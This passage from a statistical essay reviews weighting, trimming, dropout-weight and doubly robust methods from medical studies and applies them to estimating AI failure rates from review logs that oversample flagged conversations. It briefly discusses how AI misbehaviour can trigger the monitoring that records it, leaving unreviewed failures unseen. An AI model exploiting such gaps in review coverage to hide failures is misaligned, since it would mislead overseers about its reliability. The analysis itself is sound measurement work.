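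Ignoring the visits gives a badly wrong estimate of an overall failure rate, because that rate is an average level. It also gives a badly wrong estimate of how a failure rate changes over time if accounts differ in how their rates change. The reassuring result applies only to comparisons, such as one model version against another, and even there it has limits.

Mixed models for yes-or-no outcomes work on a transformed scale, such as the probit, which converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. Suppose version A of a model fails in 1% of conversations and version B in 2%. Accounts vary in how prone they are to failures, with a standard deviation of 1 on the probit scale, and each extra standard deviation of proneness doubles the chance of a review. Under the formula McCulloch and colleagues derive for probit models, the failure rates among reviewed conversations would be 3.3% and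 5.9%. The gap between the versions stays the same on the probit scale but grows from 1 to 2.6 percentage points.

The comparison also fails if selection works differently in the two groups. If failure-prone accounts are more likely to be reviewed under version B than under version A, γ and the shift are both larger for B. Buzkova and Lumley describe a difference of this kind in the homelessness trial.

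A mixed model's "average level" can also mislead when failures are concentrated in a few accounts, because it is the failure rate of an account with average proneness to failure rather than the average rate over all accounts. In the example, an account with average proneness fails only 0.05% of the time under version A, a twentieth of the version's true overall rate. To get the overall rate, the analyst has to average over the assumed distribution of accounts, including its upper tail, where most of the failures are.

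Despite these biases, McCulloch and colleagues do not recommend modelling the visits, because the reasons for a visit often go unrecorded and a simplistic model may be "more harmful than helpful". They also argue that an unverifiable assumption about missing data does little harm when a study is missing less than 5% of its measurements, but heavily affects the results when about 95% are missing, as happens if patients come about once a year or somewhat more often but could have come in any week. The invented log is missing even more, since reviewers never looked at 99.6% of the hours.

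### Simulations in which weighting did worse

For *Analysis of longitudinal data from outcome‐dependent visit processes* (2018), Neuhaus, McCulloch and Boylan talked with medical investigators about how visits come about in practice and based their simulations on what they learned. Every method they tried gave biased estimates of some effects. Mixed models that ignored the visit process had less bias than the other methods, including those proposed to correct for it.

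Gasparini, Abrams and colleagues (2019), in *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process*, reached a similar result. They simulated 200 people followed for five to ten years, and repeated each scenario 1,000 times. In the scenarios where the methods differed most, a person's hidden trait affected both how often they visited and the values measured at those visits. The only recorded characteristic was whether the person had received a treatment.

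A joint model, which estimates the hidden trait from the visits and the outcomes together, performed best, as expected, because the simulated data came from the same model. The plain mixed model overestimated the average level and underestimated the treatment effect, but Gasparini and colleagues still rank it above weighting. With weighting, the bias in the average level grew as visits became more frequent. Mixed models that adjusted for the number of visits performed worst.

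In another scenario, visits depended only on the treatment and the previous outcome, which were both recorded. Weighting and the plain mixed model both estimated the treatment effect with little or no bias. Weighting did badly, by contrast, when a hidden trait violated sequential ignorability. A defender of weighting could fairly say that no method should be expected to correct for something nobody recorded. Critics answer that unrecorded reasons for visits are normal in medicine, and that weighting is not the safest choice when they exist.

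The version of weighting in this comparison also had a flaw. Gasparini and colleagues recentred the weights by subtracting their mean and adding 1, which changes the ratios between them. If half the weights are 1 and half are 3, the mean is 2, so the weights become 0 and 2, and the observations with the smaller weight drop out. This may have made weighting look worse than it is, though it doesn't explain why Neuhaus and colleagues also found weighting biased.

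The comparison on real data is even less informative about weighting. Gasparini and colleagues applied the five methods to 239,468 kidney-function measurements from 36,527 patients in England. Compared with the other methods, the weighted analysis gave an average level about two units lower and a difference between men and women about seven times as large. But the weights depended only on the patient's sex, and women's visit intensity was just 4% lower than men's, so the weights were nearly equal and can hardly have caused such a large discrepancy.

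A more likely cause is that the two kinds of analysis treat people with many measurements differently. Suppose one patient has ten measurements and another has one. In a plain average over measurements, the first patient has 91% of the influence. A mixed model reduces that share because repeated measurements of one person are partly redundant. If the variance between patients equals the variance within each patient, the first patient's influence falls to 65%. The mixed model therefore removes some of the over-representation of frequent visitors without using any information about why they came.

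This advantage nearly disappears when the outcome is a rare failure. Suppose accounts have an average failure rate of 1%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between accounts. A single review gives very little information about an account's own rate, so ten reviews are hardly redundant. If a linear mixed model combines one account that has ten reviews with another that has one, the first gets 90% of the weight, almost the same as in the plain average. Mixed models therefore may not perform as well on AI failure rates as they did in these simulations. Balancing the accounts also doesn't help if, within each account, reviewers mostly see the conversations that went wrong.

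### What scheduled visits add

Some of the bias goes away if patients also come at times unrelated to their health. Neuhaus and colleagues found that including some regular visits protected mixed models, but not the other methods, from bias. Gasparini and colleagues, describing those results, report that weighting was still biased with regular visits included.

The two patients above show why scheduled measurements help a mixed model. If each patient has four more measurements at scheduled times, the frequent visitor's influence falls from 65% to 53% in the mixed model, which is close to an equal share. In the plain average it falls from 91% to 74%, which is still far from equal. In a weighted analysis, scheduled visits dilute the unscheduled ones, but the unscheduled ones still have the wrong weights. When failures are rare, the mixed model again behaves much like the plain average, and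 the frequently reviewed account keeps 72% of the influence.

When Gasparini and colleagues added yearly visits to a scenario with strong selection, the plain mixed model estimated the average level, the treatment effect and the time trend without bias. But people in that scenario had a median of nine visits over five to ten years, so most of the visits were scheduled. A log that consists mainly of flagged conversations is very different, because most of its records are unscheduled.

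A simpler option is to analyse only the scheduled visits. Lokku and colleagues note that this can protect against bias even when the current outcome triggers the other visits, but it discards usable data if the recorded history explains those visits. For estimating a failure rate, the discarded records may be less useful than they seem, as the targeted reviews in the invented log were.

Comparing scheduled visits with unscheduled ones can also reveal a problem. McCulloch and colleagues did this for haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, in 20 patients who had received bone-marrow transplants. Haemoglobin fell by 0.025 units a day in the data from unscheduled visits and by 0.011 in the data from scheduled visits, a statistically significant difference. A developer could use routine reviews to check the weighted rate from flags and complaints, provided that both cover the same kinds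 of use.

All of this assumes that visits actually follow the schedule. Lokku and colleagues suggest checking this by dividing the study into periods and counting how many patients have no visits, one visit or several visits in each. They did this for 473 patients with childhood-onset lupus, whose clinic wanted to see them at least every six months. In an average six-month period, 22% of patients did not come, 39% came once and 39% came more than once. In a study of 6,470 healthy children, fewer than 3% had more than one visit in the period around a recommended check-up, but more than 67% had none. The visits that did happen mostly followed the schedule, but with so many missed, the schedule protects against bias only if the reasons for missing a visit are unrelated to the child's health.

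Companies have an advantage over clinics here, because they can review any conversation they have logged, while clinics lose data when patients miss appointments. But reviewers can still postpone routine reviews when many flags come in, and those may be the weeks when the model is failing most.

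## The Waterloo simulations: trimming helped little when observation caused the large weights

Tompkins and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada could test trimming directly because their simulations, unlike the homelessness trial, had large weights and a known right answer. Their advice to cap weights at the 95th percentile comes from these simulations. In the invented log, that cap either changed nothing or badly distorted the estimate. Their paper appeared in *Statistical Methods in Medical Research* in 2025, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

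### Treatment weights and intensity weights

Sicker patients are often more likely to get the treatment a researcher is studying, and treatment weights correct for this. Each patient's weight is 1 divided by their chance of being treated, or by their chance of not being treated if they went untreated. For patients with a 20% chance of treatment, the weight is 5 if they were treated and 1.25 if they were not, since their chance of going untreated was 80%.

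Coulombe, Moodie and Platt proposed multiplying this weight by the inverse intensity weight. If the treated patient's visit has an intensity weight of 3, its combined weight is 15.

A developer comparing two model versions that users chose for themselves would need both kinds of weight, because people with harder tasks may prefer the newer version. Estimating one model's overall failure rate requires only the intensity weights.

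### Results in six settings

Each data set contained repeated observations of 100 simulated people, for whom treatment raised a continuous outcome by 0.5. Tompkins and colleagues varied how strongly people's characteristics influenced who got the treatment and when observations took place. For each of six combinations of these strengths, they generated 1,000 data sets and fitted correct models for both kinds of weight. They then capped the weights at every percentile from the 50th to the 100th (no trimming).

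In the table, relative bias is the average error divided by the true effect. Mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias.

| How informative treatment was | How informative observation was | Relative bias, no trimming | Relative bias, best cut-off | Mean squared error, no trimming | Mean squared error, best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly | Weakly | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
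| Moderately | Weakly | -0.056 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Strongly | Weakly | -0.060 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Weakly | Moderately | -0.016 | -0.016 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Weakly | Strongly | -0.015 | -0.015 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Moderately | Moderately | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.018 |

Trimming helped when treatment was moderately or strongly informative, and the best cut-offs were near the 95th percentile. The gain was modest, with mean squared error falling from 0.022 to 0.017. Only about a sixth of that fall came from removing a relative bias of -0.056 (an average estimate of 0.472 instead of 0.5), and the rest came from lower variance.

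When treatment was weakly informative and observation was moderately or strongly informative, no cut-off did better than leaving the weights untrimmed. There was little bias to correct, since an unbiased method could easily show a relative bias of -0.015 by chance in 1,000 data sets. Trimming is usually meant to reduce the variance, but it didn't do so here. The variance tended to rise as the cut-off got lower, perhaps because the weights even out chance differences in the characteristics that drive the outcome, and trimming undoes part of this.

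The labels for the observation settings are somewhat misleading. The observation model in the "weakly" informative setting can cause substantial bias. With that model and randomised treatment, the unweighted estimate was 0.883 instead of 0.5. Between the weak and moderate settings, the main coefficient changes from 0.6 to -0.75, which reverses its sign but barely increases its size. By the preprint's formulas, untreated people are observed about twice as often as treated people in the weak setting and about a sixth as often in the moderate one. The difference in results may therefore depend as much on who is seldom observed as on how informative the observations are.

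It is also unclear how large the treatment weights were. In the preprint's table of weight sizes, treatment weights and combined weights have identical figures, even in a setting where 10% of the intensity weights exceed 5. At least one set of figures is almost certainly wrong. When treatment is weakly informative, everyone's chance of treatment is between 50% and 62%, so a correct treatment weight cannot exceed about 2.7. Yet in the table, about 4% of the treatment weights exceed 20 when observation is moderately or strongly informative.

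Tompkins and colleagues take this as a sign that one process can affect the weights estimated for the other. That could happen if they fitted the treatment model to visits instead of people. Untreated people visit less in these settings, so they would look rarer than they are. A copying mistake is a simpler explanation. Either way, the simulations are better evidence of what trimming did to the estimates than of which weights were responsible.

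### Why the recommendation is still the 95th percentile

Tompkins and colleagues nevertheless recommend capping combined weights at the 95th percentile when some are extreme. In their simulations, this cap helped when treatment caused the large weights and made almost no difference when observation caused them. An analyst who doesn't know the cause therefore has little to lose by capping.

The abstract of the published version is worded more cautiously and refers to "scenarios where weight trimming should and should not be used". Tompkins uses the same wording in the thesis abstract.

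Estimating an overall AI failure rate involves no treatment weights, so the cap loses its main benefit. Whether it is still harmless depends on how the weights are distributed. In the most informative observation setting, the intensity weights of untreated people vary smoothly, and capping them at their 95th percentile would remove about 13% of their total. In the invented log with scarce quiet reviews, the same rule removes 98% of the total weight, because the weights jump from 10 to 10,000 with none in between. An analyst can calculate the share of weight a cap would remove before choosing one, without looking at any outcomes.

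The reported results also leave out the most extreme cases. Tompkins and colleagues tried three more combinations, in which treatment and observation were both at least moderately informative and at least one was strongly informative. They omitted the results because some estimated probabilities of treatment were 0 or 1, which made the analysis fail.

Another difference is that AI failures are rare. The simulated outcome is roughly bell-shaped, so hardly any observation is more than four standard deviations from the average. With a failure rate of 0.0686%, as in the invented log, every success is very close to the average and every failure is 38 standard deviations above it. A single failure with a large weight can therefore move the estimate much further than any observation in the Waterloo simulations could. The simulations do not show that either capping large weights or leaving them untrimmed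 is safe in such a log.

The simulations estimate a treatment effect instead of an average level, but the difference matters less here because Tompkins and colleagues treat the untreated group's average outcome as known. An error in the treated group's average therefore can't be offset by a similar error in the untreated group's, as it might be in an ordinary comparison.

### When the model for the weights is wrong

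Tompkins and colleagues fitted correct models in the trimming study, but a developer can't count on having the correct model of what triggers reviews. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, trimming helped mainly when the model for treatment weights was wrong, which is also evidence that large weights are not always harmful.

In the hardest scenario, logistic regression gave a weight of 10 or more to 0.52% of untreated people. Random forests, which average many decision trees and can pick up interactions and nonlinear effects automatically, gave weights that large to 0.48%, and their largest weight was nearly twice that of logistic regression. Yet before trimming, the bias was 30.3% with logistic regression and 11.6% with random forests. Boosted trees, a related method, produced far fewer large weights, and trimming did not reduce their bias in any scenario.

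The best cut-off for logistic regression was the 95th percentile when the model was mildly wrong and the 87th when it was moderately wrong. In the mildly wrong case, trimming reduced the bias from 17.7% to 7.8%. An analyst with real data does not know how wrong the model is, so cannot tell which cut-off to use.

One way to choose a cap is to simulate data similar to one's own. Hsiao and Waller (2025), in *Inverse sampling intensity weighting for preferential sampling adjustment*, did this for maps based on scattered measurements, such as air pollution maps. Researchers may take more measurements where they expect high values, so a measurement from a sparsely covered area gets a large weight. Hsiao and Waller cap these weights because deleting the observations instead could remove rare information.

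To choose the cap, they simulated 100 maps, tried several caps and kept the one that gave the most accurate predictions. Under this cap, an observation can count at most 100 times as much as one from a place with average sampling intensity.

A cap that gives good predictions may not give a good estimate of the overall average. When Hsiao and Waller used this cap with the true weights, the predictions were among the best of 16 methods, but the estimated average was 26% too low. Without weights, the estimate was 11% too high. The cap probably did not cause the low estimate, since capping usually moves an estimate back towards the unweighted one, but choosing the cap by how well it predicted did not prevent the error.

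A developer who uses simulation to set a cap should therefore judge the cap by the error in the estimated failure rate. The simulation would also need an assumed failure rate for quiet use, the rate the log contains least information about.

### Which variables belong in the intensity model

Tompkins and colleagues ran another simulation to find out which variables the intensity model should include. They assigned treatment at random, so they needed only intensity weights. Three variables affected the timing of observations: the treatment, a fixed trait whose average differed between treated and untreated people, and a trait that changed over time. Both traits also affected the outcome. The table shows the results for 100 people and a true effect of 0.5.

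| Variables in the intensity model | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None (unweighted) | 0.383 | 0.181 |
| Treatment | 0.383 | 0.181 |
| Changing trait | 0.318 | 0.137 |
| Fixed trait | 0.169 | 0.057 |
| Treatment and fixed trait | 0.111 | 0.040 |
| Both traits | 0.100 | 0.036 |
| All three | 0.043 | 0.028 |

Without weights, the estimated effect was 77% too large. Weighting by treatment alone did not change this, because it left the mix of people within each treatment group the same.

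Leaving out the changing trait raised the bias from 0.043 to 0.111, because the trait affected both the observations and the outcome. A researcher used to treatment weights might overlook it because it was unrelated to treatment. In an AI log, task difficulty could play the same role.

When the changing trait affected only the observations, including it left the mean squared error at 0.018. Tompkins and colleagues therefore advise including any variable that might be related to both the observations and the outcome. They contrast this with treatment weights, where earlier research found that including variables related only to treatment can increase the variance.

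This advice may not hold for variables that strongly affect observation. In the simulation, the changing trait raised the intensity by a factor of at most about 1.8. Suppose instead that half of a company's use is in a country where reviewers look at conversations 100 times as often as elsewhere, and that failures are equally common everywhere. Including country makes the weights differ by a factor of 100 and reduces the effective sample size to about 4% of the number of reviews. Leaving country out would cause no bias, but the analyst would have to be confident that the failure rates are the same.

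Some bias remained even with all three variables in the model, and it did not shrink with more data. It was 0.030 with 50 people, 0.043 with 100 and 0.033 with 500. This is odd, because a correct model should leave almost no bias in large samples. In the trimming study, when observation was weakly informative, the biases without trimming were similar in size (0.02 to 0.03 in absolute terms), although two had the opposite sign. If these biases also come from an unexplained feature of the simulation, capping the weights near the 95th percentile may have removed them only by coincidence.

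### Malaria in Uganda

Tompkins and colleagues also applied both kinds of weight to a study of malaria in Uganda. They compared 69 children whose households got water from unprotected sources, such as rivers and open wells, with 218 whose households used protected sources. The children had clinic appointments about every three months and also came when they were ill. They made 1,386 visits, of which 574 were unscheduled. Clinicians diagnosed malaria at 179 of the 1,386 visits (12.9%).

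The treatment weights corrected for differences between households, such as wealth and type of dwelling. The intensity weights used similar characteristics, plus the water source and whether the child had malaria at the last visit. The table shows the odds ratio for malaria with unprotected versus protected water.

| Weights | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 1.07 to 2.21 |
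| Treatment only | 1.39 | 1.00 to 1.93 |
| Intensity only | 1.74 | 1.23 to 2.47 |
| Both | 1.53 | 1.10 to 2.12 |
| Both, trimmed | 1.51 | 1.09 to 2.08 |

Using both kinds of weight gives almost the same answer as using neither, because the two corrections nearly cancel. Someone who compared only those two results might wrongly conclude that neither correction mattered.

Trimming made almost no difference, but the largest combined weight was only 13.19. The description of the cap is also inconsistent. The preprint gives the 95th percentile of the combined weights as 3.83 but reports that 8.44% of them exceed 5, which is impossible because at most 5% can exceed the 95th percentile.

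These results cover only the first six months. Tompkins and colleagues chose that limit because their dropout simulation had shown that the method is sensitive to informative dropout. Over the whole study, the largest combined weight was 36.22, and trimming changed the odds ratio only from 2.17 to 2.19. The length of follow-up affected the results far more than the cap did.

The study is a weak test of whether weighting can recover a failure rate. As in the HIV study, current illness prompted many of the visits, so sequential ignorability is doubtful. An odds ratio can still be correct, because if malaria makes a visit ten times as likely in both groups, the factor of ten cancels. But the share of time that children have malaria would then be about 1.5%, not 12.9%.

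## The Toronto simulations: trimming cut variance and added bias

Dropout probably explains why the length of follow-up mattered so much in the malaria study. Over the whole study, 69% of the children left for reasons that Tompkins and colleagues thought might be related to malaria, compared with at most 1.5% in the first six months.

George Stefan and Eleanor Pullenayegum, who work in Toronto, correct for such departures with a second set of weights. They describe the method in *Inverse-intensity weighted generalized estimating equations with irregularly measured longitudinal data* (*Statistics in Medicine*, July 2026). They also use simulations to measure how trimming affects the combined weights.

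### A weight for people who leave

The combined weight is the inverse intensity weight divided by the chance that the person has not yet dropped out:

w(t) = h(X(t)) / [exp(γ′Z(t)) × P(D > t)]

Here D is the time of dropout, and P(D > t) is the probability, given the recorded history, that dropout comes after time t. If half of the accounts with a certain history have left by the tenth week, a review of an account that remains counts double.

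Suppose 1,000 accounts use a model equally often. The model fails in 10% of conversations for 100 of them, perhaps because their tasks are harder, and in 1% for the other 900. The failure rate in the first month is 1.9%. If 60 of the 100 then leave, the rate in the second month is 1.4%, although the model is no better. Weighting each of the remaining 40 by 1/0.4, or 2.5, returns the estimate to 1.9%.

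Whether a developer should make this correction depends on what happens to the people who leave. Stefan and Pullenayegum assume that the outcome still exists after dropout, as it does for a depressed patient who quits a trial. A user who cancels an account, or whose account the company closes, has no more conversations. In that case 1.4% is the true failure rate of the second month's use, and 1.9% is what the rate would have been if nobody had left. The 1.9% figure is still better for comparing model versions, because otherwise a version could look good when its failures had driven users away. If the 60 users had instead moved to a plan under which the company keeps no logs, 1.9% would be the true rate. When a developer withdraws a model, all use of it ends, so there is nothing to correct for.

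The formula needs a change if people can leave only at an observation. A doctor may tell a recovered patient not to come back, or a reviewer may shut down an agent after confirming a failure. If the history included the shutdown, the agent's chance of another review would be zero, which violates positivity. Stefan and Pullenayegum therefore leave the dropout status out of the history and use

P(D > t) = S / (S + odds)

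where S is the chance that someone who had stayed would have gone unobserved since the last observation, and "odds" means the odds of having left at that observation. Suppose 20% leave at a review, so the odds are 0.25. Immediately afterwards S is 1 and the dropout weight is 1.25. After a gap in which one would have expected three reviews, S is about 0.05 and the weight is about 6. Someone who reappears after a long silence therefore gets a large weight.

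### Two hundred simulated patients

The simulated outcome resembles a depression score, and its average falls from about 16 to about 8 over 16 units of time. Patients with higher scores are more likely to drop out. In the mildest setting, 20% of patients drop out, and each extra point multiplies the odds of dropping out at a visit by a factor of about 1.6. In the most extreme setting, 80% drop out and that factor is about 4.5.

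Stefan and Pullenayegum estimated the area under the curve of the average score, whose true value under their formula is about 163. The table gives the results for 1,000 data sets of 200 people each. The root mean squared error is calculated from the bias and the standard error. The bootstrap estimates the standard error by repeating the analysis on resampled data. Coverage is the share of 95% bootstrap intervals that contain the true value.

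| Share dropping out | Cut-off percentile | Bias | Actual standard error | Root mean squared error | Bootstrap standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | -0.19 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 96% |
| 20% | 99.9th | -0.28 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 97% |
| 20% | 99.5th | -0.49 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 95% |
| 20% | 99th | -0.60 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 95% |
| 60% | None | -1.3 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 84% |
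| 60% | 99.9th | -1.6 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 87% |
| 60% | 99.5th | -2.6 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 88% |
| 60% | 99th | -3.0 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 84% |
| 80% | None | -3.4 | 14 | 14.4 | 8.2 | 78% |
| 80% | 99.9th | -3.6 | 12 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 80% |
| 80% | 99.5th | -4.7 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 83% |
| 80% | 99th | -5.4 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 78% |

Trimming at the 99th percentile reduced the typical error by about a third in the mildest setting and by 45% in the most extreme one. A few observations caused most of the instability. The simulation's formulas imply roughly 1,000 visits per data set in the mildest setting, so a cap at the 99.9th percentile lowers only about one weight, but it reduced the standard error from 2.8 to 2.1.

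The error was still falling at the 99th percentile, the lowest cut-off they tried, so a lower one might have done better in samples of this size. The case for trimming is weaker in larger samples, because trimming added bias in every setting, while the bias without trimming shrank towards zero as the sample grew to 2,000 people. If both standard errors in the most extreme setting fall with the square root of the sample size, the untrimmed estimate becomes more accurate than the trimmed one at somewhere between about 1,100 and 8,200 people, depending on how much of the trimmed estimate's bias comes from the small sample. Many deployment logs cover far more accounts than that.

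Visit intensity varies by a factor of less than two across scores from 3 to 21, which cover nearly all the patients, so the extreme weights must come mostly from the dropout probabilities. These simulations therefore also don't test trimming large intensity weights, which had no benefit in the Waterloo simulations.

The direction of the bias can depend on where the weights come from. In these simulations the sickest patients leave, so capping the weights of those who remain makes the estimate too low. In a failure-triggered log, capping large intensity weights usually makes the normalised estimate too high. A single cap on the combined weights could therefore bias an estimated failure rate in either direction.

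### A steadier estimate with an unreliable interval

In the most extreme setting, coverage is 78% both without trimming and with a cap at the 99th percentile, but the intervals miss the true value for different reasons. Without trimming, they are too narrow because the bootstrap standard error is 8.2, while the actual standard error is 14. The bootstrap probably underestimates the error because most data sets lack the rare observation with an enormous weight, and resampling cannot produce it.

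With the cap, the intervals have about the right width, since the bootstrap standard error of 5.9 is close to the actual 5.7. But they are centred too low on average, because the estimates have a bias of -5.4. That bias is nearly a full standard error, and it alone would reduce the coverage of a correctly sized interval to about 84%. Stefan and Pullenayegum also used only 100 bootstrap samples per data set, so the ends of each interval are imprecise.

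In both harder settings, trimming at the 99th percentile gave the smallest error, and trimming at the 99.5th gave the best coverage. A developer who wants the best single figure for a dashboard might reasonably choose the 99th percentile. One who has to show that the failure rate is below a limit needs an interval that contains the true rate as often as it should, and no cut-off provided that in these settings.

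Stefan and Pullenayegum recommend bootstrap standard errors, and possibly trimming if the weights are very extreme and dropout is common or strongly related to the outcome. The bootstrap improved on the standard errors that ordinary software reports. Without trimming, those standard errors gave coverage of only 69% in the most extreme setting.

### The depression trial

Stefan and Pullenayegum applied the method to the first stage of STAR\*D, a large American trial of treatments for depression. Every patient in that stage took citalopram. The protocol recommended visits after 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 weeks, but many patients came earlier or later. Doctors could advise patients to move to the next stage early if they had intolerable side effects or had not improved after about nine weeks. Leaving the first stage was therefore often a sign that the drug was not working.

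The outcome was a score from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning more severe depression. The visit model used the time until the next recommended visit, how far behind schedule each patient was, the last score and the patient's background. The dropout model used the starting score and the percentage change since then. Stefan and Pullenayegum treated dropout before week 12 as informative if the recorded reason could have been related to depression.

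They trimmed the weights at both ends, raising the smallest to the 1st percentile and lowering the largest to the 99th. For the first four weeks, the average score was similar with and without dropout weights. After that, the weighted average was higher, so ignoring dropout slightly exaggerated the patients' improvement. The two curves moved closer again near week 12.

The researchers compared only trimmed estimates, so we can't tell from the trial how much the cap on the weights mattered. In the simulations, trimming biased the scores downwards when sicker patients left. If it did the same in the trial, the correction without trimming would be larger than the one they found.

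### Why two groups disagree about dropout weights

Tompkins and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In their dropout simulation, a person's treatment and two fixed characteristics affected when they left. The researchers compared several methods, including one that multiplied treatment, intensity and dropout weights, in data sets of 50, 100 and 500 people.

When only treatment affected dropout, the method was unbiased even without dropout weights. When the other characteristics also affected dropout, adding dropout weights usually reduced the bias somewhat, but it increased the variance and often left substantial bias. Methods that corrected only for treatment or only for observation often did better, and sometimes using no weights did too. Tompkins and colleagues advise against adding the dropout weights.

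Dropout weights clearly helped in the Toronto simulations. Weighting for intensity alone left bias even in large samples. So did treating everyone as present to the end, as Buzkova and Lumley did with the homelessness trial. Dropout weights still helped when the fitted dropout model wrongly treated the score's effect on leaving as constant, although the effect tripled over time.

Tompkins and colleagues blame the intensity weights, because they argue that estimating them requires uninformative dropout. Stefan and Pullenayegum suspect instead that dropout weights looked unhelpful because dropout in the Waterloo simulation did not depend on anything that changed over time.

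Neither explanation fits the Waterloo formulas well. The intensity model included the characteristics that affected dropout, one of them through a trait that changed over time, so dropout should not have distorted the intensity weights in a large sample. Correct dropout weights should also work when only fixed characteristics matter.

A shortage of people late in the study is a more likely cause. With the strongest dropout, a treated person with average characteristics had only about a 1% chance of remaining to the end. If the fixed trait was one standard deviation above average, the chance was below 0.1%. In a sample of a few hundred, most such people have dropped out by the end, and weighting cannot replace them. Stefan and Pullenayegum similarly found that, with 200 people, correct weights left a bias of -3.4 when 80% dropped out. Only a rerun of the Waterloo simulation with many more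 people could settle whether the shortage is the cause.

### Departures that the log does not explain

Dropout weights require the time of each departure, which is unknown when patients simply stop coming or users stop opening an app. Stefan and Pullenayegum suggest setting a rule, such as counting lupus patients as gone after two years without a visit when they should come every six months. A developer could similarly choose a period of inactivity, but would have to check whether the estimate depends on that choice.

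A more serious problem is that deployment logs don't record most failures. In the Toronto simulations, patients leave because of a score that a clinician has just measured, and the dropout model includes that score. But a user may leave because of a bad answer that no reviewer read. The dropout weights cannot correct for that departure unless some recorded signal, such as a complaint or an abandoned conversation, reflects the failure.

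Some users leave before anyone has reviewed them. Zhang, Heath and colleagues (2025) prove in *Omitting patients with no follow-up leads to bias* that excluding such people biases the intensity weights and therefore the estimate. In their simulations, the bias grew as visits became rarer and follow-up shorter. In STAR\*D, the exclusion exaggerated how fast patients improved.

The error can be large. Suppose one type of account averages 0.1 reviews a month and another averages 1, so their true intensities differ by a factor of 10. Among accounts with at least one review in the month, the averages are about 1.05 and 1.58, so the estimated intensities differ by a factor of only 1.5. The weights are then far too similar, and the estimate stays close to the raw share of failures, much as it does after heavy trimming. A developer who builds the data set from a table of reviews would make this mistake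 automatically, because the table omits accounts with no reviews.

### Letting the data choose the cut-off

Trimming weights at a percentile such as the 95th or 99th is arbitrary. In *Doubly robust estimation, optimally truncated inverse‐intensity weighting and increment‐based methods* (2012), Pullenayegum and Feldman proposed choosing the cut-off that minimises the mean squared error of the estimate. They tested the idea in simulations and applied it to a study of juvenile dermatomyositis, a childhood disease of the muscles and skin.

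Mean squared error includes bias, which one cannot calculate without some idea of the true answer. Pullenayegum and Feldman get this from a model of increments, the changes in a patient's outcome from one measurement to the next. This model can also produce an estimate without weights.

An increment model requires repeated reviews of the same accounts. In many logs, most accounts have one review or none, so there are few changes to model. The developer would need another way to predict how often the AI fails when no one is reviewing it.

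The invented log with scarce quiet reviews shows how much depends on that prediction. Reviewers look at 98 quiet hours, each with a weight of 10,000. Let k be the average number of failures they find there. For the known-total estimate, the cap that minimises mean squared error is

cap = 10,000 × k / (1 + k)

The best cap depends on the quiet failure rate, which the analyst does not know. At the true rate of 0.02%, k is 0.0196 and the best cap is about 190. At 0.2% the best cap would be about 1,640, and at 1% about 4,950. Reviewers usually find no quiet failures in such a log, and an analyst who put the observed rate of zero into the formula would give the quiet reviews no weight.

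### Adding a model of the outcome

Pullenayegum and Feldman also used their increment model to build a doubly robust estimator, one that is right in large samples if either the model for the weights or the model for the outcome is right. A simple version for a deployment log is

estimate = [Σ q + Σ w(Y − q)] / total hours

where q is the predicted chance of failure in an hour. The first sum runs over all hours, reviewed or not, and the second runs over reviewed hours only. The second sum corrects the predictions by comparing them with what reviewers found.

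In the original invented log, reviewers look at 1 in 1,000 quiet hours. If the outcome model puts the quiet failure rate at 0.1%, five times too high, its predictions add up to 1,470 failing hours instead of 686. Among the quiet hours reviewed, the model predicts 0.98 failures, but reviewers find only 0.196 on average. Multiplying the difference by the weight of 1,000 gives 784 hours, and subtracting these from 1,470 gives the correct total of 686. If instead the predictions are right and the weights are wrong, the differences average zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the total.

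This protects against a wrong model but does little to reduce instability. When a quiet failure appears, Y is 1 and q is close to 0, so the failure still adds about 1,000 hours. The outcome model would reduce the variance substantially only if it could predict which quiet hours fail.

Trimming also removes much of the protection against a wrong model prediction. With quiet reviews at 1 in 10,000 and a cap of 10, the correction lowers the predicted 1,470 hours by less than one hour, leaving the estimate at 0.147%. The cap would do no harm if the prediction were right, but the capped reviews could no longer show whether it was.

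Coulombe and Yang (2024), in *Multiply robust estimation of marginal structural models in observational studies*, extended the idea to treatment effects. Their estimator uses two models to correct for who gets the treatment and two for when observations happen, and only one model in each pair has to be right. Unlike the simpler weighting, it needs the baseline intensity. It also assumes that dropout is unrelated to the outcome given the treatment, so it does not solve the problem that Stefan and Pullenayegum address. Stefan and Pullenayegum suggest a similar extension of their own method as future work.

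If both models are wrong, a doubly robust estimate can be worse than one that relies on a single model. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* found this under some conditions, but the doubly robust methods still did better in several other scenarios. *Double Robust Variance Estimation with Parametric Working Models* (2024) supports using the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty, which should remain valid when only one of the models is right. The Toronto results suggest that a few extreme weights could still make bootstrap intervals too narrow.

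To use a doubly robust estimator, a developer needs predictions for every hour of use, including unreviewed hours. An automatic classifier that scores all conversations could supply them if it uses only information available for every conversation. Both models still depend on sequential ignorability. If the failure itself triggers the review, as in one version of the invented log, a model trained on the reviews learns the same inflated quiet failure rate, so the doubly robust estimate is as wrong as the weighted one.

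## Arthritis visits: when the current flare triggers the observation

People with arthritis often visit a clinic because their joints have flared up, so the flare the researcher wants to measure is also the reason for the measurement. Sequential ignorability therefore fails, as it does when an AI's misbehaviour sets off the monitor that records it.

Statisticians respond with sensitivity analysis. They compute the estimate under a range of assumed values for a sensitivity parameter, which describes how strongly the current outcome triggers observation.

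### Why nobody can estimate the trigger from the log

An analyst can estimate how past complaints affect reviews because software records complaints for every account. Estimating how the current outcome affects reviews would require knowing in which unopened accounts the AI is misbehaving at that moment, and nobody can know that without opening them.

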